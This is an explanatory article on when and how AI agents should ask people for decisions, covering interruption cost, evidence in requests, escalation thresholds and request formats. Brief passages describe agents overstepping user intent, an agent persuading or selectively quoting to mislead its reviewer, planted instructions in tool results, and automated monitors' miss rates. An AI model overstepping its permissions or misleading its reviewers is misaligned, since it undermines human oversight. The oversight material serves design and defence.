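# How AI agents should ask people for decisions: interruption load, supporting evidence and decision quality

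## What it means for an AI agent to ask for a decision

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, choosing each step based on the result of the last. For example, a program that looks up an order, reads the refund rules and pays the refund is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about those rules is not. The term has no settled definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, but most descriptions include some independent planning and action over several steps. Agents now write software, answer customers and process paperwork, and much of this work reaches a point where a person should decide. The agent may need permission, lack a fact or be unable to finish, so it stops and sends someone a request.

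Each time an AI agent asks a person for a decision, it takes some of that person's attention, and the answer may be wrong. The agent therefore has to work out when a request is worth the attention it takes and what the request must contain to get a good answer.

### How a run stops and starts again

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, instructions and tools. A tool is a function for reading or changing something outside the model, such as searching an order database, sending an email or paying out money. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and the details to use, such as "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software hits an error or a limit on turns. The whole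 sequence is called a run.

A person can step in after the model writes a tool call and before the software executes it. In OpenAI's developer toolkit, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool and returns the pending call with the saved state of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the same run continues from that state. If the call is rejected, the tool does not run and the model receives a message about the rejection, which the developer can word for that particular call, as OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains. The saved state can be stored in a file or a database, so the pause can last seconds or days.

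LangChain warns that its LangGraph library for building agents, which has a similar feature, restarts an interrupted step from the beginning, repeating anything the step did before the pause. A step that paid a refund and then asked a question would pay the refund twice. LangChain also advises developers to check prices, stock and policy again after a long wait, because they may have changed by the time the approval arrives.

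Either the developer or the model can decide that a person should be asked. A developer who marks a tool as needing approval has decided in advance that a person will review its use, sometimes only under a condition, such as a refund above 500 dollars. The model proposes the refund as usual and may have no doubt about it. In other cases, the model asks a question because its instructions leave something open. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) take the broadest view in *Act or Escalate?*, where they treat every tool call, response or committed change as an implicit choice to act instead of asking for guidance. They call passing the decision to a person "escalation".

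### Three kinds of request

An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can read orders and issue refunds. Forty-one days after delivery, a customer requests a refund for a $4,000 espresso machine that she says arrived with a cracked boiler. The shop refunds purchases within 30 days. After that, it refunds only goods that arrived damaged, and only "if the customer reported the damage promptly". She says she phoned the day after delivery, but the agent cannot read the phone records, and the policy does not define "promptly".

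The agent could send an approval request, which asks for permission to carry out one stated action, such as paying this customer 4,000 dollars. A good answer permits the action if it ought to happen and refuses it otherwise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists several replies beyond a plain yes or no that a developer can offer in an application built on its coding agent. These include approving with changes (here, a smaller refund), rejecting with a reason, and approving while saving a standing rule that lets later matching calls skip the prompt. A standing rule applies to requests that nobody has seen yet, so saving one carelessly can do more damage than carelessly approving a single action.

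The agent could instead ask a clarification question, which requests information or a preference that the agent lacks. For example, it might ask whether a phone call the next day counts as a prompt report. A good answer is true and specific enough to act on. "Yes, go ahead" would be a poor answer because it wouldn't clarify the policy. Anthropic's tool for such questions presents two to four options for each, and Anthropic suggests adding a free-text choice because the model's options won't always include what the user wants.

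The remaining possibility is a handover, in which the agent asks a person to take over the task. A single reply is not enough, and a good response is for someone with the authority and knowledge to take on the case and finish it. OpenAI's guide to building agents lists repeated failure as one trigger for human intervention, such as when a customer-service agent still cannot work out what the customer wants after several attempts. A handover also has to be recognisable as one. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) requires that a principled "I should not decide this" be distinguishable from silence, a timeout or a crash, which existing systems may record in the same way.

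Twilio's *Introducing A2H* makes the same division. It proposes a protocol for messages from agents to people, with separate calls for authorising an action, collecting information and escalating to human support. Twilio uses "escalate" only for this handover to support, while DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use "escalation" for any decision that goes to a person.

An agent can choose the wrong kind of request. In the refund case, it lacks a fact and the definition of a word. If it sends an approval request anyway, a yes will release the money even though no one has settled whether the phone call took place or whether it would count.

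### The same refund, asked two ways

The shortest version of the request reads "Approve refund?" The sample program in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide does slightly better: it prints the name of the agent, the name of the tool and the details of the call, asks whether the person approves, and treats anything except "y" or "yes" as a refusal. For the espresso machine that would add an order number and the figure 4,000. A fuller request might look like this:

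An AI agent asks a person to approve a refund of 4,000 dollars to a customer's card for order 58213. It quotes clause 4.2 of the policy: "Refunds within 30 days of delivery. Later refunds only for goods damaged on arrival, if the customer reported the damage promptly." The agent reports that the order was delivered on 3 March and that the customer first complained in writing on 13 April, with a photograph of a cracked boiler. It adds that it could not establish whether she phoned on 4 March, as she states, because it has no access to the call log. It also lists three alternatives, which are to check the call log before deciding, to offer a repair, or to refuse and give the reason.

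With this information, the reviewer can see that the case depends on a phone call and that somebody with access to the log can look it up. The best reply is probably "check the log first" rather than yes or no, and the bare request gives her no reason to think of it. She could look up the order and the policy herself, but on a busy afternoon it is more likely that nobody will.

Refunds are a standard example in this literature. OpenAI's guide to building agents lists refund approval among the judgement-heavy tasks that suit agents, but it also lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent has grown. IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions that may need a checkpoint. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, an agent proposes a credit above a policy threshold, and a human reviewer changes the amount and records the reason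 as goodwill. The new amount crosses a second threshold, so the reviewer's decision also needs approval from another reviewer.

### What a request costs and what the answer is worth

Interruption load is the total burden that requests put on a person. It depends on how many there are, when they arrive, and how long they take to read and answer. As an invented example, suppose the bare request takes five seconds and the fuller one takes ninety. At 80 requests a day, the bare requests would take about seven minutes, a small part of someone's job, provided the person looks nothing up. The fuller ones would take two hours, about a quarter of the job.

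Decision quality is how often the person approves what should be approved and refuses what should be refused, or, for a question, gives the right answer. Measuring it requires a standard for which decisions are right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assign a labour cost to each escalation and a larger error cost to each wrong action by the agent, but no cost to a wrong human answer, because their model treats the person's preference as the truth that the agent tries to predict. That is reasonable when the question is which of two films someone would rate more highly. It is less reasonable for the refund, where a tired reviewer may approve a payment that they would refuse after seeing the call log. The sensible standard there is what a careful person who had the relevant facts would decide.

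A person answering an approval request can approve something that should be refused or refuse something that should be approved. These errors do different harm. If the person wrongly approves a 4,000 dollar payment, the money may never be recovered, while a customer who is wrongly refused will probably complain and have the decision reviewed. The unsafe approval rate measures the first error as the share of requests deserving refusal that the person approves.

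A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of these errors when bad requests are rare. If 1 request in 100 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time, but her unsafe approval rate is 100% because she approves every bad request.

The same holds with real error rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent in place of a person. A fast filter, told to err towards blocking, checks each action first, and a slower check then reviews whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted, the filter alone let through 6.6%, and the full process let through 17%. Applying those rates to 1,000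 requests, of which 10 are bad, gives the following expected counts.

| Reviewer | Good requests refused, of 990 | Bad requests approved, of 10 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 99.0% |
| Fast filter alone | 84 | 0.7 | 91.5% |
| Both stages | 4 | 1.7 | 99.4% |

Judged by overall accuracy, the filter that stops nine in ten bad requests looks worse than no review, and the full process looks barely better than approving every request. The exact figures deserve little weight because the 1% share is an assumption and 52 actions is a small sample, but the ordering would stay the same even if the figures were off by a good deal.

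This also limits what an organisation can learn from its approval logs. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify agents' actions, because a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. But a perfect reviewer of this stream would refuse only 1% of requests, so a high approval rate, such as the 93% that Anthropic reports for permission prompts in its coding agent, is compatible with either careful review or no review. To tell which occurred, the organisation would need to know which requests were bad.

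### Evidence and explanation

The clause, the delivery date and the photograph in the fuller refund request are supporting evidence, meaning material the reviewer can check. The request could also have included an explanation, the agent's own account of why it proposes something, such as "this refund is consistent with policy and the customer appears genuine". An explanation can be true and useful, and parts of it may be checkable, but a reviewer who accepts it without checking is relying on the agent's judgement, which she was supposed to review.

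Some items are hard to classify as evidence. A confidence score, which IMDA suggests including, looks like data, but when the agent produces the score, it is only the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97% across the models, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The value of an item as evidence also depends on whether the reader can check it. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which accompanies a complicated shell command with a plain-language explanation of what the command will do. An engineer can check the explanation against the command, but someone who cannot read shell commands has only the explanation to go on.

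Anthropic removed the agent's own messages from what its automated reviewer sees, so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removed the results of tool calls, mainly because text planted in a file or web page could carry hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer did worse on the test of overstepping actions. Anthropic acknowledges that without them, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. The reviewer here is a model, and people may respond differently.

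Even genuine evidence can mislead a reviewer. The agent chooses what to include, so it could accurately quote the half of clause 4.2 that allows late refunds for damaged goods and omit the half about prompt reporting. The customer's email is good evidence that she claims to have phoned, but weak evidence that she did.

How much information a request should include is disputed. IMDA advises keeping requests short and sparing people long logs and raw data, but also including useful additional data such as the risk of the action. It does not explain how to tell when more detail stops being useful. Evidence can help a reviewer, who cannot catch a bad refund if nothing in the request distinguishes it from a good one. But evidence takes time to read, and people with a queue to clear may stop reading it. It may also persuade them wrongly, since a request with a clause number and a photograph looks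 carefully prepared whether or not it is. Accepting an AI system's proposal when it is wrong is called overreliance, and a good track record encourages it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. For example, a reviewer who has just seen 99 well-documented and correct refunds has good reason to expect the hundredth to be correct too.

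## Theory of when asking is worth a person's time

If the harm from interrupting a person and the harm from an agent's mistake can be measured on the same scale, the agent can compare them and choose the less harmful course. Researchers were making this comparison for office software in the 1990s, and several recent models of language-model agents build on it.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

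*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a person opened and offered to put meetings in the calendar. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the person wanted one, or do nothing.

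Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a score between zero and one for how good it is for the user. Asking is typically a little worse than acting when the person wants the appointment, because it adds a step, and better than acting when they don't. Invented scores that follow this order might look like this:

| Program's choice | Person wants to schedule | Person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
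| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The expected utility of a choice is the average of its two scores, weighted by the probability of each case. At a 50% chance that the person wants to schedule, acting has an expected utility of 0.60, asking 0.70 and doing nothing 0.55, so the program should ask. The best choice changes at the probabilities where the top two choices have equal expected utility. With these scores, the program should do nothing below 29%, ask between 29% and 67%, and act above 67%.

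The boundaries depend on the user's attention. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse for someone focused on another task. Lowering its score from 0.2 to 0 raises the upper boundary from 67% to 75%, which widens the range where asking is best. But an unwanted question is also worse for that person. If its score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as well, asking is best only between 44% and 67%, a narrower range than with the original scores.

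When LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it could do something that demanded less of the user than a question: it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to them. It also delayed its offers of help, because Horvitz had found that people spent more time on longer messages before they wanted help. If the user didn't answer a question, the program waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

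### When nobody replies

Giving up was harmless for LookOut because users could always open the calendar themselves, but it does more damage when other people are waiting for the decision. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) address this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, an article from 2002. They worked on Electric Elves, software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each researcher's assistant could reschedule meetings, order lunch and propose its user as a speaker. It often had to judge whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user knew, but constant questions would have been disruptive, and a user who was out of contact might not reply, leaving everyone else waiting.

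A single choice between asking and acting handles this badly, and Scerri and colleagues report that it failed dramatically when they tried it. They instead had the assistant plan a sequence of actions in advance. For example, it could ask its user, tell the other attendees that the meeting will start late if the user hasn't replied, and finally decide for itself. The delay inconveniences people but allows time for a better decision. The researchers chose among sequences using a Markov decision process, a standard way to find the series of actions with the best expected result when the outcome of each step is uncertain. In the refund case, the agent might ask the returns manager, tell the customer after a day that the decision needs more time, and then try another reviewer.

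Scerri and colleagues assume that the agent has no guarantee of when a person will answer or how good the answer will be. The agent may not even know whether the person has seen the request, for instance if it was sent by email. They also found that users sometimes wanted to make certain decisions themselves, whatever the calculation recommended, and so added constraints that could force or forbid particular actions. A standing rule in a modern coding agent serves much the same purpose.

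Machine-learning researchers have studied a related problem called learning to defer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe it as letting a classifier route cases to a human expert, and they cite Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes the system as jointly learning how to predict and when to defer. Other methods ask a question when a model's uncertainty passes a chosen level. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) include a 2023 paper by Ren and colleagues on robots that ask for help among these methods, and object that they do not directly consider how bad a mistake would be.

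### The escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the level from the costs. Suppose the agent has probability p of being right. If it acts, it pays nothing when it is right and the cost of an error when it is wrong, which averages (1 − p) × the cost of an error. If it asks, it pays the cost of asking every time. Asking is cheaper when the cost of asking is less than (1 − p) × the cost of an error, so the agent should ask when:

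p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If the loss from asking is 5 and the loss from an error is 100, the threshold is 95%, and an agent that is 90% sure should ask. If the loss from an error is only 20, the threshold drops to 75%, and the same agent should go ahead. An instruction such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" can't suit both cases.

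The rule requires a calibrated agent, meaning one that is right in 90% of the cases where it estimates a 90% chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in these estimates shifts the effective threshold by the same amount in the opposite direction, and that the expected loss grows with the size of the bias. Suppose the threshold is 95% and the agent overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points. It will then act whenever its real chance is at least 85%. At a real chance of 86%, acting has an expected loss of 14, compared with 5 for asking.

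An agent that underrates itself loses at most 5 by asking a needless question, while one that overrates itself can lose up to 95 by failing to ask. A developer who doubts an agent's calibration should therefore make it lean towards asking, provided the person's answers are reliable.

A constant bias is also easier to correct than one that varies by task, because a developer could measure and subtract it. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, one model's estimates of its own performance were too low on loan applications and too high on toxic comments, so its average estimate looked almost right.

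### An adviser who makes mistakes

That derivation assumes the person's answer is always right. Shaikh allows the adviser to be wrong, but the adviser in that paper is a larger language model, not a person. A small model starts on a problem and at each step can hand it to the larger one, which succeeds with probability q.

At the last step, handing over costs the price of the handover plus (1 − q) × the cost of an error. Keeping the problem costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error. The small model should hand over when:

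p < q − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

With a perfect adviser, q is 1 and the formula is the same as before. The derivation doesn't assume that the adviser is a model, so it also applies to a person who is right with probability q. An agent should therefore send fewer requests to a less reliable reviewer. If a question counts as a loss of 5 and an error as a loss of 100, the agent should ask a person who is right 90% of the time only when its own confidence is below 85%. For a person who is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 65%.

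Handing over earlier in the task also saves the cost of finishing the work, but waiting reveals more about how the work is going. In Shaikh's simulation, a rule that counted the running cost but not the value of waiting handed over 62% of problems at the first token, the smallest unit of text the model produces, and got 93.4% of answers right. A rule that also counted the information gained by waiting handed over only 40% of problems in total, got 96.0% right and cost less.

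Shaikh treats q as the same for every problem, but the paper's own test with real models shows that this overstates the adviser's accuracy on the problems referred to it. On 257 programming problems, the larger model solved 80.9% overall but only 54 of the 97 that the small model had failed, or 56%, because problems that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the other. The value of a request depends on the adviser's accuracy on the cases it is actually asked about. A returns manager who decides 90% of all refunds correctly may do much worse on the ones with missing phone records.

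Shaikh also has a more general result on miscalibration that doesn't assume a constant bias. If the model switches between its two options at the point where their expected losses are equal, its excess loss is at most the loss from an error multiplied by the average gap between its estimated and true chances of error. If an error has a loss of 100 and the estimates are off by 4 percentage points on average, the excess loss is at most 4 per decision. Most of the damage comes from cases where the model is confidently wrong. In the simulation, Shaikh made some failing cases look like successes. As the share of failing cases disguised this way rose from 0 to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of problems handed over fell from 47% to 37% even though the model needed more help. Changing the threshold would not fix these cases, because the model's signals look the same for them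 as for the cases it gets right.

### The refund with and without evidence

A person's accuracy also depends on what the agent sends, so a refund request with supporting evidence needs a separate calculation from a bare one. This example uses invented costs and isn't taken from any of these papers. Suppose an error costs 100 and the agent is 75% sure that the refund is right. A bare request costs 5, and the reviewer decides wrongly 30% of the time. A request with evidence costs 8, and her error rate falls to 10%.

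| Option | Cost of asking | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Send a bare request | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Send a request with evidence | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Once the reviewer's mistakes are counted, the bare request is the worst of the three options. It would clearly be the best if she were always right, with an expected loss of 5 compared with 25 for acting alone. By the formula for a fallible adviser, an agent should send a bare request only if it is less than 65% sure, and a request with evidence only if it is less than 82% sure. An agent that is 75% sure should therefore ask only if it can include evidence.

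Including evidence is better than making a bare request when it reduces the expected loss from errors by more than the added reading burden. Here, evidence reduces the expected loss by 20 and adds 3 in reading. If an error caused a loss of less than 15, a bare request would be better than a request with evidence, but the agent should usually act without asking at those stakes. With these figures, a bare request is the best of the three options only if the agent also has less than about a 37% chance of being right.

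The result depends on how much the evidence lowers the error rate, which has to be measured in experiments with people. The calculation also treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals as equally harmful, and it leaves out other reasons for involving a person. For example, a company may want a named manager to be accountable for every large payment, even if the agent is more accurate.

### Questions that could change the decision

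An agent that asks a clarification question still makes the decision itself, so it needs to know how much the answer would improve that decision. Dong and colleagues measure this using the value of information, a concept from decision theory. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and works out the expected utility of its best action now. For each possible answer to a question, it updates those probabilities and calculates the expected utility of the action that would then be best. The question's value is the average of these new utilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the utility of acting now. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the burden of asking it, then repeats the process, and acts when no question is worth asking.

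In the refund case, paying at 75% confidence has an expected error cost of 25. Asking someone to check the call log is worth 25 if the check would settle the matter. Suppose the agent could instead ask whether the customer has bought from the shop before, and the answer would move its estimate to either 90% or 60% with equal probability. It would pay the refund either way, so that question is worth nothing. A rule of asking whenever the agent is uncertain cannot distinguish between these two questions.

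The same calculation can handle unreliable answers. Suppose a colleague says whether the refund is owed and is wrong 30% of the time in either direction. A "no" lowers the agent's estimate from 75% to 56%, which still favours paying, so the answer is worthless and asking wastes time. If the colleague is wrong only 10% of the time, a "no" lowers the estimate to 25% and the agent refuses. That answer is worth 15, well above the loss of 8 from asking. With an approval request, the agent has to obey the reply however unreliable the reviewer is. This is why the bare request in the table loses 35, when an agent free to discount the answer would lose only 30.

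Dong and colleagues had language models estimate all the probabilities, including how likely the user was to give each answer. They tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending flights and shopping online. A correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. In two cases they describe, each question deducted 0.05 points. The agent stopped asking about the animal when it was only 55% sure, because the expected gain from another question was too small to justify the deduction. In the medical case, the agent was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis, but it kept asking questions and changed the diagnosis. If the agent had simply stopped at 90% confidence, it would have asked unnecessary questions about the animal and kept the wrong diagnosis.

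Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without tuning of its own. It did worst when questions were expensive. They varied the cost per question on the animal and medical tasks with Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and compared the method with the best alternative at each cost:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
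|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best alternative was never to ask, and the agent's negative score shows that the penalties for its questions outweighed what it gained from them. The agent may have overestimated what it would learn, because the models' estimates were less well calibrated for the medical cases and any error in them affects the method. So the evidence for the rule is weakest where a person's time is most valuable. An agent that serves busy people would need a check that its estimates of a question's value are still reliable when the penalty for asking is realistic.

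### Several agents, one person

A person who runs several agents has one queue of questions, and answering one question delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent hasn't been told one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, and the records of earlier orders may or may not contain it.

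In each period, an agent can search the records or do a unit of other work, such as extracting suppliers' prices. It can also send the manager a question, which stays open while the agent keeps working. The manager is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. Delays, searches, sent questions and answers all carry penalties, and the aim is to minimize the total.

Repeated searching becomes less promising, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the requirement at all. If p is the probability that the requirement is there and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is, the chance of success after k failures is:

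pα(1 − α)^k ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

With p at 60% and α at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chances for the next five are 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%.

Wang and colleagues calculate when an agent should stop searching for a requirement and when it should ask a manager who is available half the time. They assign a penalty of 1 to each period of delay, 1 to each answer and 0.1 to each search. If an agent with a question already open finds the requirement itself, it avoids the answer and an average wait of two periods, a total penalty of 3. Another search is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 3.3%, which allows at most five searches. When to ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the manager. If that penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it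 is 8, after three.

An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner. It can do that work while the manager considers the question, whereas searching the records would take time away from it. An agent with nothing else to do would sit idle while waiting, so it may as well search first. In another of the paper's examples, the requirement has a 50% chance of being in the records, and one search is certain to find it if it is there. An agent with no other work searches first and has a 50% chance of needing the manager. With one unit of other work, the best policy is to ask immediately, and the chance that the manager has to answer rises to 75%.

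That policy works only if the agent can withdraw its question. If the manager is unavailable, the agent searches and cancels the question when it finds the answer. If it couldn't cancel, it should search first. In the example, allowing withdrawal reduces the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the manager answers more often.

A saving of 1.4% does little to justify the extra interruptions. By the paper's formula, it disappears if the charge for sending a question rises from 1 to 1.1, and few organisations could estimate that charge so precisely. The effect of other work is more robust. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the best number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. They conclude that how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

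### Which question to answer first

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on one task at a time can always give the best order for answering a queue of questions. This includes scoring each question by its urgency and the chance that a search will settle it, then answering the highest score first. Their example has three purchases and a manager who is always available. Purchase A is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that the records contain its requirement. Purchase B is less urgent, and the chance is 10%. Purchase C is the least urgent, and only the manager can settle it.

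With only A and B waiting, answering A first is slightly better, with a total cost of 6.100 against 6.135 for answering B first. Adding C to the queue reverses the best order of A and B, although neither has changed. The total cost is now 7.360 if the manager answers B first and 7.650 if the manager answers A first. This is because A's agent will probably find its own answer while the manager deals with B, which frees the manager for C.

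An exact solution has to consider every combination of states across all the tasks, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The Pairwise Coordination Policy solves exactly only for single tasks and pairs. It calculates the expected penalty for each task with its own manager, then for each pair of tasks sharing one manager. The difference is the penalty that sharing adds for that pair. For example, suppose two tasks need a manager who is available half the time, and each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The less urgent task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. The policy sums these added penalties to estimate future penalties, and in each period it picks the plan with the lowest total.

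In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the best possible and never more than 1.87% above it. Its average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking and 29% lower than that of searching once before asking. Both are weak baselines, since a policy that made the same calculation for each task but ignored the queue was only 1.2% above the best possible on average. In a separate set of simulations, the benefit of accounting for the queue grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

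Wang and colleagues also tested the policies with a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, doing the purchasing work and a script playing the manager. Accounting for the queue made a clear difference only when the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive. In that setting, it reduced costs by an average of 11.2% compared with the policy that ignored the queue. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks and the savings varied widely, although their calculations for the theoretical model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. When the manager was always available and searches were expensive, the two policies had exactly the same cost. A company with a few agents and reviewers who respond quickly could probably use a simpler policy.

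### Wrong answers and longer requests

The models differ in which parts of a real request they include.

| Work | Choices | Can the answer be wrong? | Effect of the request's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz | Act, ask or do nothing | Not modelled separately | None |
| Scerri and colleagues | A planned series of transfers and delays | Yes | Not part of the problem definition |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Act or escalate | No | None |
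| Shaikh | Continue or hand to a stronger model | Yes, at a fixed rate | Adds to the cost only |
| Dong and colleagues | Ask or act | The calculation allows it | Changes a question's value, not its cost |
| Wang and colleagues | Search, work or ask | No | None |

Shaikh comes closest to including evidence. The small model passes on its partial reasoning, its tool results and any material it has retrieved, and Shaikh says the cost of escalating should include the text the larger model has to reread. But q stays the same whatever the small model sends, so in the formula extra text only adds to the cost, and it would be best to send nothing.

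Wang and colleagues assume that answers and search results are correct so that they can study timing separately from reliability. Their agents never proceed on a guess. In practice, an old order may contain an outdated delivery limit, and if the records are wrong more often than the manager, the policy will send agents to search when they should ask. They also assume that every answer takes one period, but a request with evidence takes longer to read and delays everyone else in the queue.

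The refund example can include that delay. Suppose each unit of the reviewer's time adds a total cost of 1 across the other waiting cases. The full request then costs 26, the bare request 40 and acting alone still 25, so the agent should now act alone. Asking stops being worthwhile when the delay cost reaches about 0.9 per unit of her time, while a request with evidence remains better than a bare one until that cost exceeds about 5.7. With these invented figures, a busy queue justifies sending fewer requests well before it justifies leaving out the evidence.

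## What request formats require an agent to send

Most published request formats leave supporting evidence optional. A format, or schema, lists the fields a message can contain, the type of value each one takes, and which ones the sender may leave out. Software can use it to reject a message that is missing a required field before anyone receives it.

A format shows what its designers thought a request needed, but not whether people decide better when they receive one. The designers have tested this very little. Shahid and colleagues, whose CHAP protocol is still a draft, list comparative studies among the remaining work and recognise that structured review could encourage "mechanical approval". In *A2H*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried their protocol on one simulated fault in an online service. They list how it differs from an ordinary chat-based agent but give no measurements for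 the comparison.

### Five formats compared

CHAP has two main ways to consult a person. In a review, someone judges a finished draft or proposal. In a "whisper", an agent asks a narrow question during a task. In one of the protocol's examples, a staff-help bot asks the HR team whether parental leave for adoption follows the same rules as for a biological child. The whisper includes three possible answers and a deadline, and if nobody replies in time, the answer defaults to "needs-case-by-case".

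A2H, which is separate from the Twilio protocol of the same name, has four types of message: a request for permission, a clarification question, a request for missing data, and a notification that needs no reply. Each message has a one-line summary, a body with the details and a list of actions the person can choose. The agent must also state why it is asking, what has happened so far and what it needs.

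The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Its elicitation feature lets a server, the program that offers a tool, ask the user questions partway through a tool call. Vercel, a web-hosting company, gives the examples of asking the user to choose between two accounts and to confirm a deletion. The request consists of a message and a simple form. A developer can make parts of the form compulsory for the user, but the server still doesn't have to justify the question.

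LangGraph has the most permissive request format. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, a developer can send the person any value that can be written in JSON, a common text format for data.

Coding agents often have their own question tools, such as Anthropic's multiple-choice tool. Microsoft's *Chat Channel* documents a similar format for chat applications, in which each option needs an identifier and a label, while a description and a "recommended" mark are optional.

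| Format | Main fields | Is supporting evidence mandatory? | Who writes the request | Possible answers | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAP, from Shahid and colleagues | Whisper: question, options, deadline, default. Review: the draft | No, citations are optional | Agent writes whispers; a coordinating service can open reviews | Whisper: one of the options. Review: approve, reject, edit, abstain, escalate | A whisper's default applies |
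| A2H, from Liang and colleagues | Type, summary, body, actions | No, although the agent must describe the context | Agent | Allow or deny, choose an option, or supply data | Agent waits; no default described |
| Elicitation, from the Model Context Protocol | Message and form | No | Tool's server | Accept, decline, cancel | None of the three answers means "no reply" |
| LangGraph, from LangChain | Anything the developer chooses | No | Developer's code | Anything the developer supports | Waits indefinitely |
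| Chat questions, from Microsoft | Options with a label; description optional | No field for it in an option | Agent or a connected tool | Accept, decline, cancel | None of the three answers means "no reply" |

In most of these formats, the agent or tool explains its own request, so the person receives only an explanation unless the developer adds something they can check. CHAP has the most support for evidence. An agent's draft can cite a particular tool call and include a hash of the call's input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from content, and it changes if the content does. A reviewer with access to the original record can therefore confirm that the agent quoted it correctly.

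CHAP also uses "evidence" in a different sense, to mean its log of messages. The log can prove that a manager approved a refund on a certain day, but not that the shop owed the money.

Several formats limit how people can answer. An MCP user can decline or cancel a request, but neither option lets them reply with a question. An older copy of the MCP documentation on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, recommends offering alternatives if the user declines and asking again later if they cancel. A2H is inconsistent, since the expected answers to its permission requests are "allow" and "deny", but the sample buttons in its message format include "Modify".

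CHAP lets a reviewer edit the agent's proposal and record whether the edit kept the same decision or replaced it. In one example, a law firm partner raises a liability cap from 12 months of fees to 24, which counts as a different decision. This distinction helps whoever maintains the agent, because poor wording and poor judgement require different fixes.

In a related argument, Tallam (2026) writes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that the software controlling what agents may do needs more options than "allow" and "deny". It should also be able to pause, escalate, modify, defer or roll back an action, or narrow the agent's powers. In the refund case, it should defer the action.

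### What changed in the Model Context Protocol

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the continuous session between an application and a server, so every message must now include the information needed to handle it. This also changed how a tool resumes after a question. In ExMCP, a software library for the protocol, the tool returns a request for input, the application asks the user, and the application then repeats the original call with the user's answer attached.

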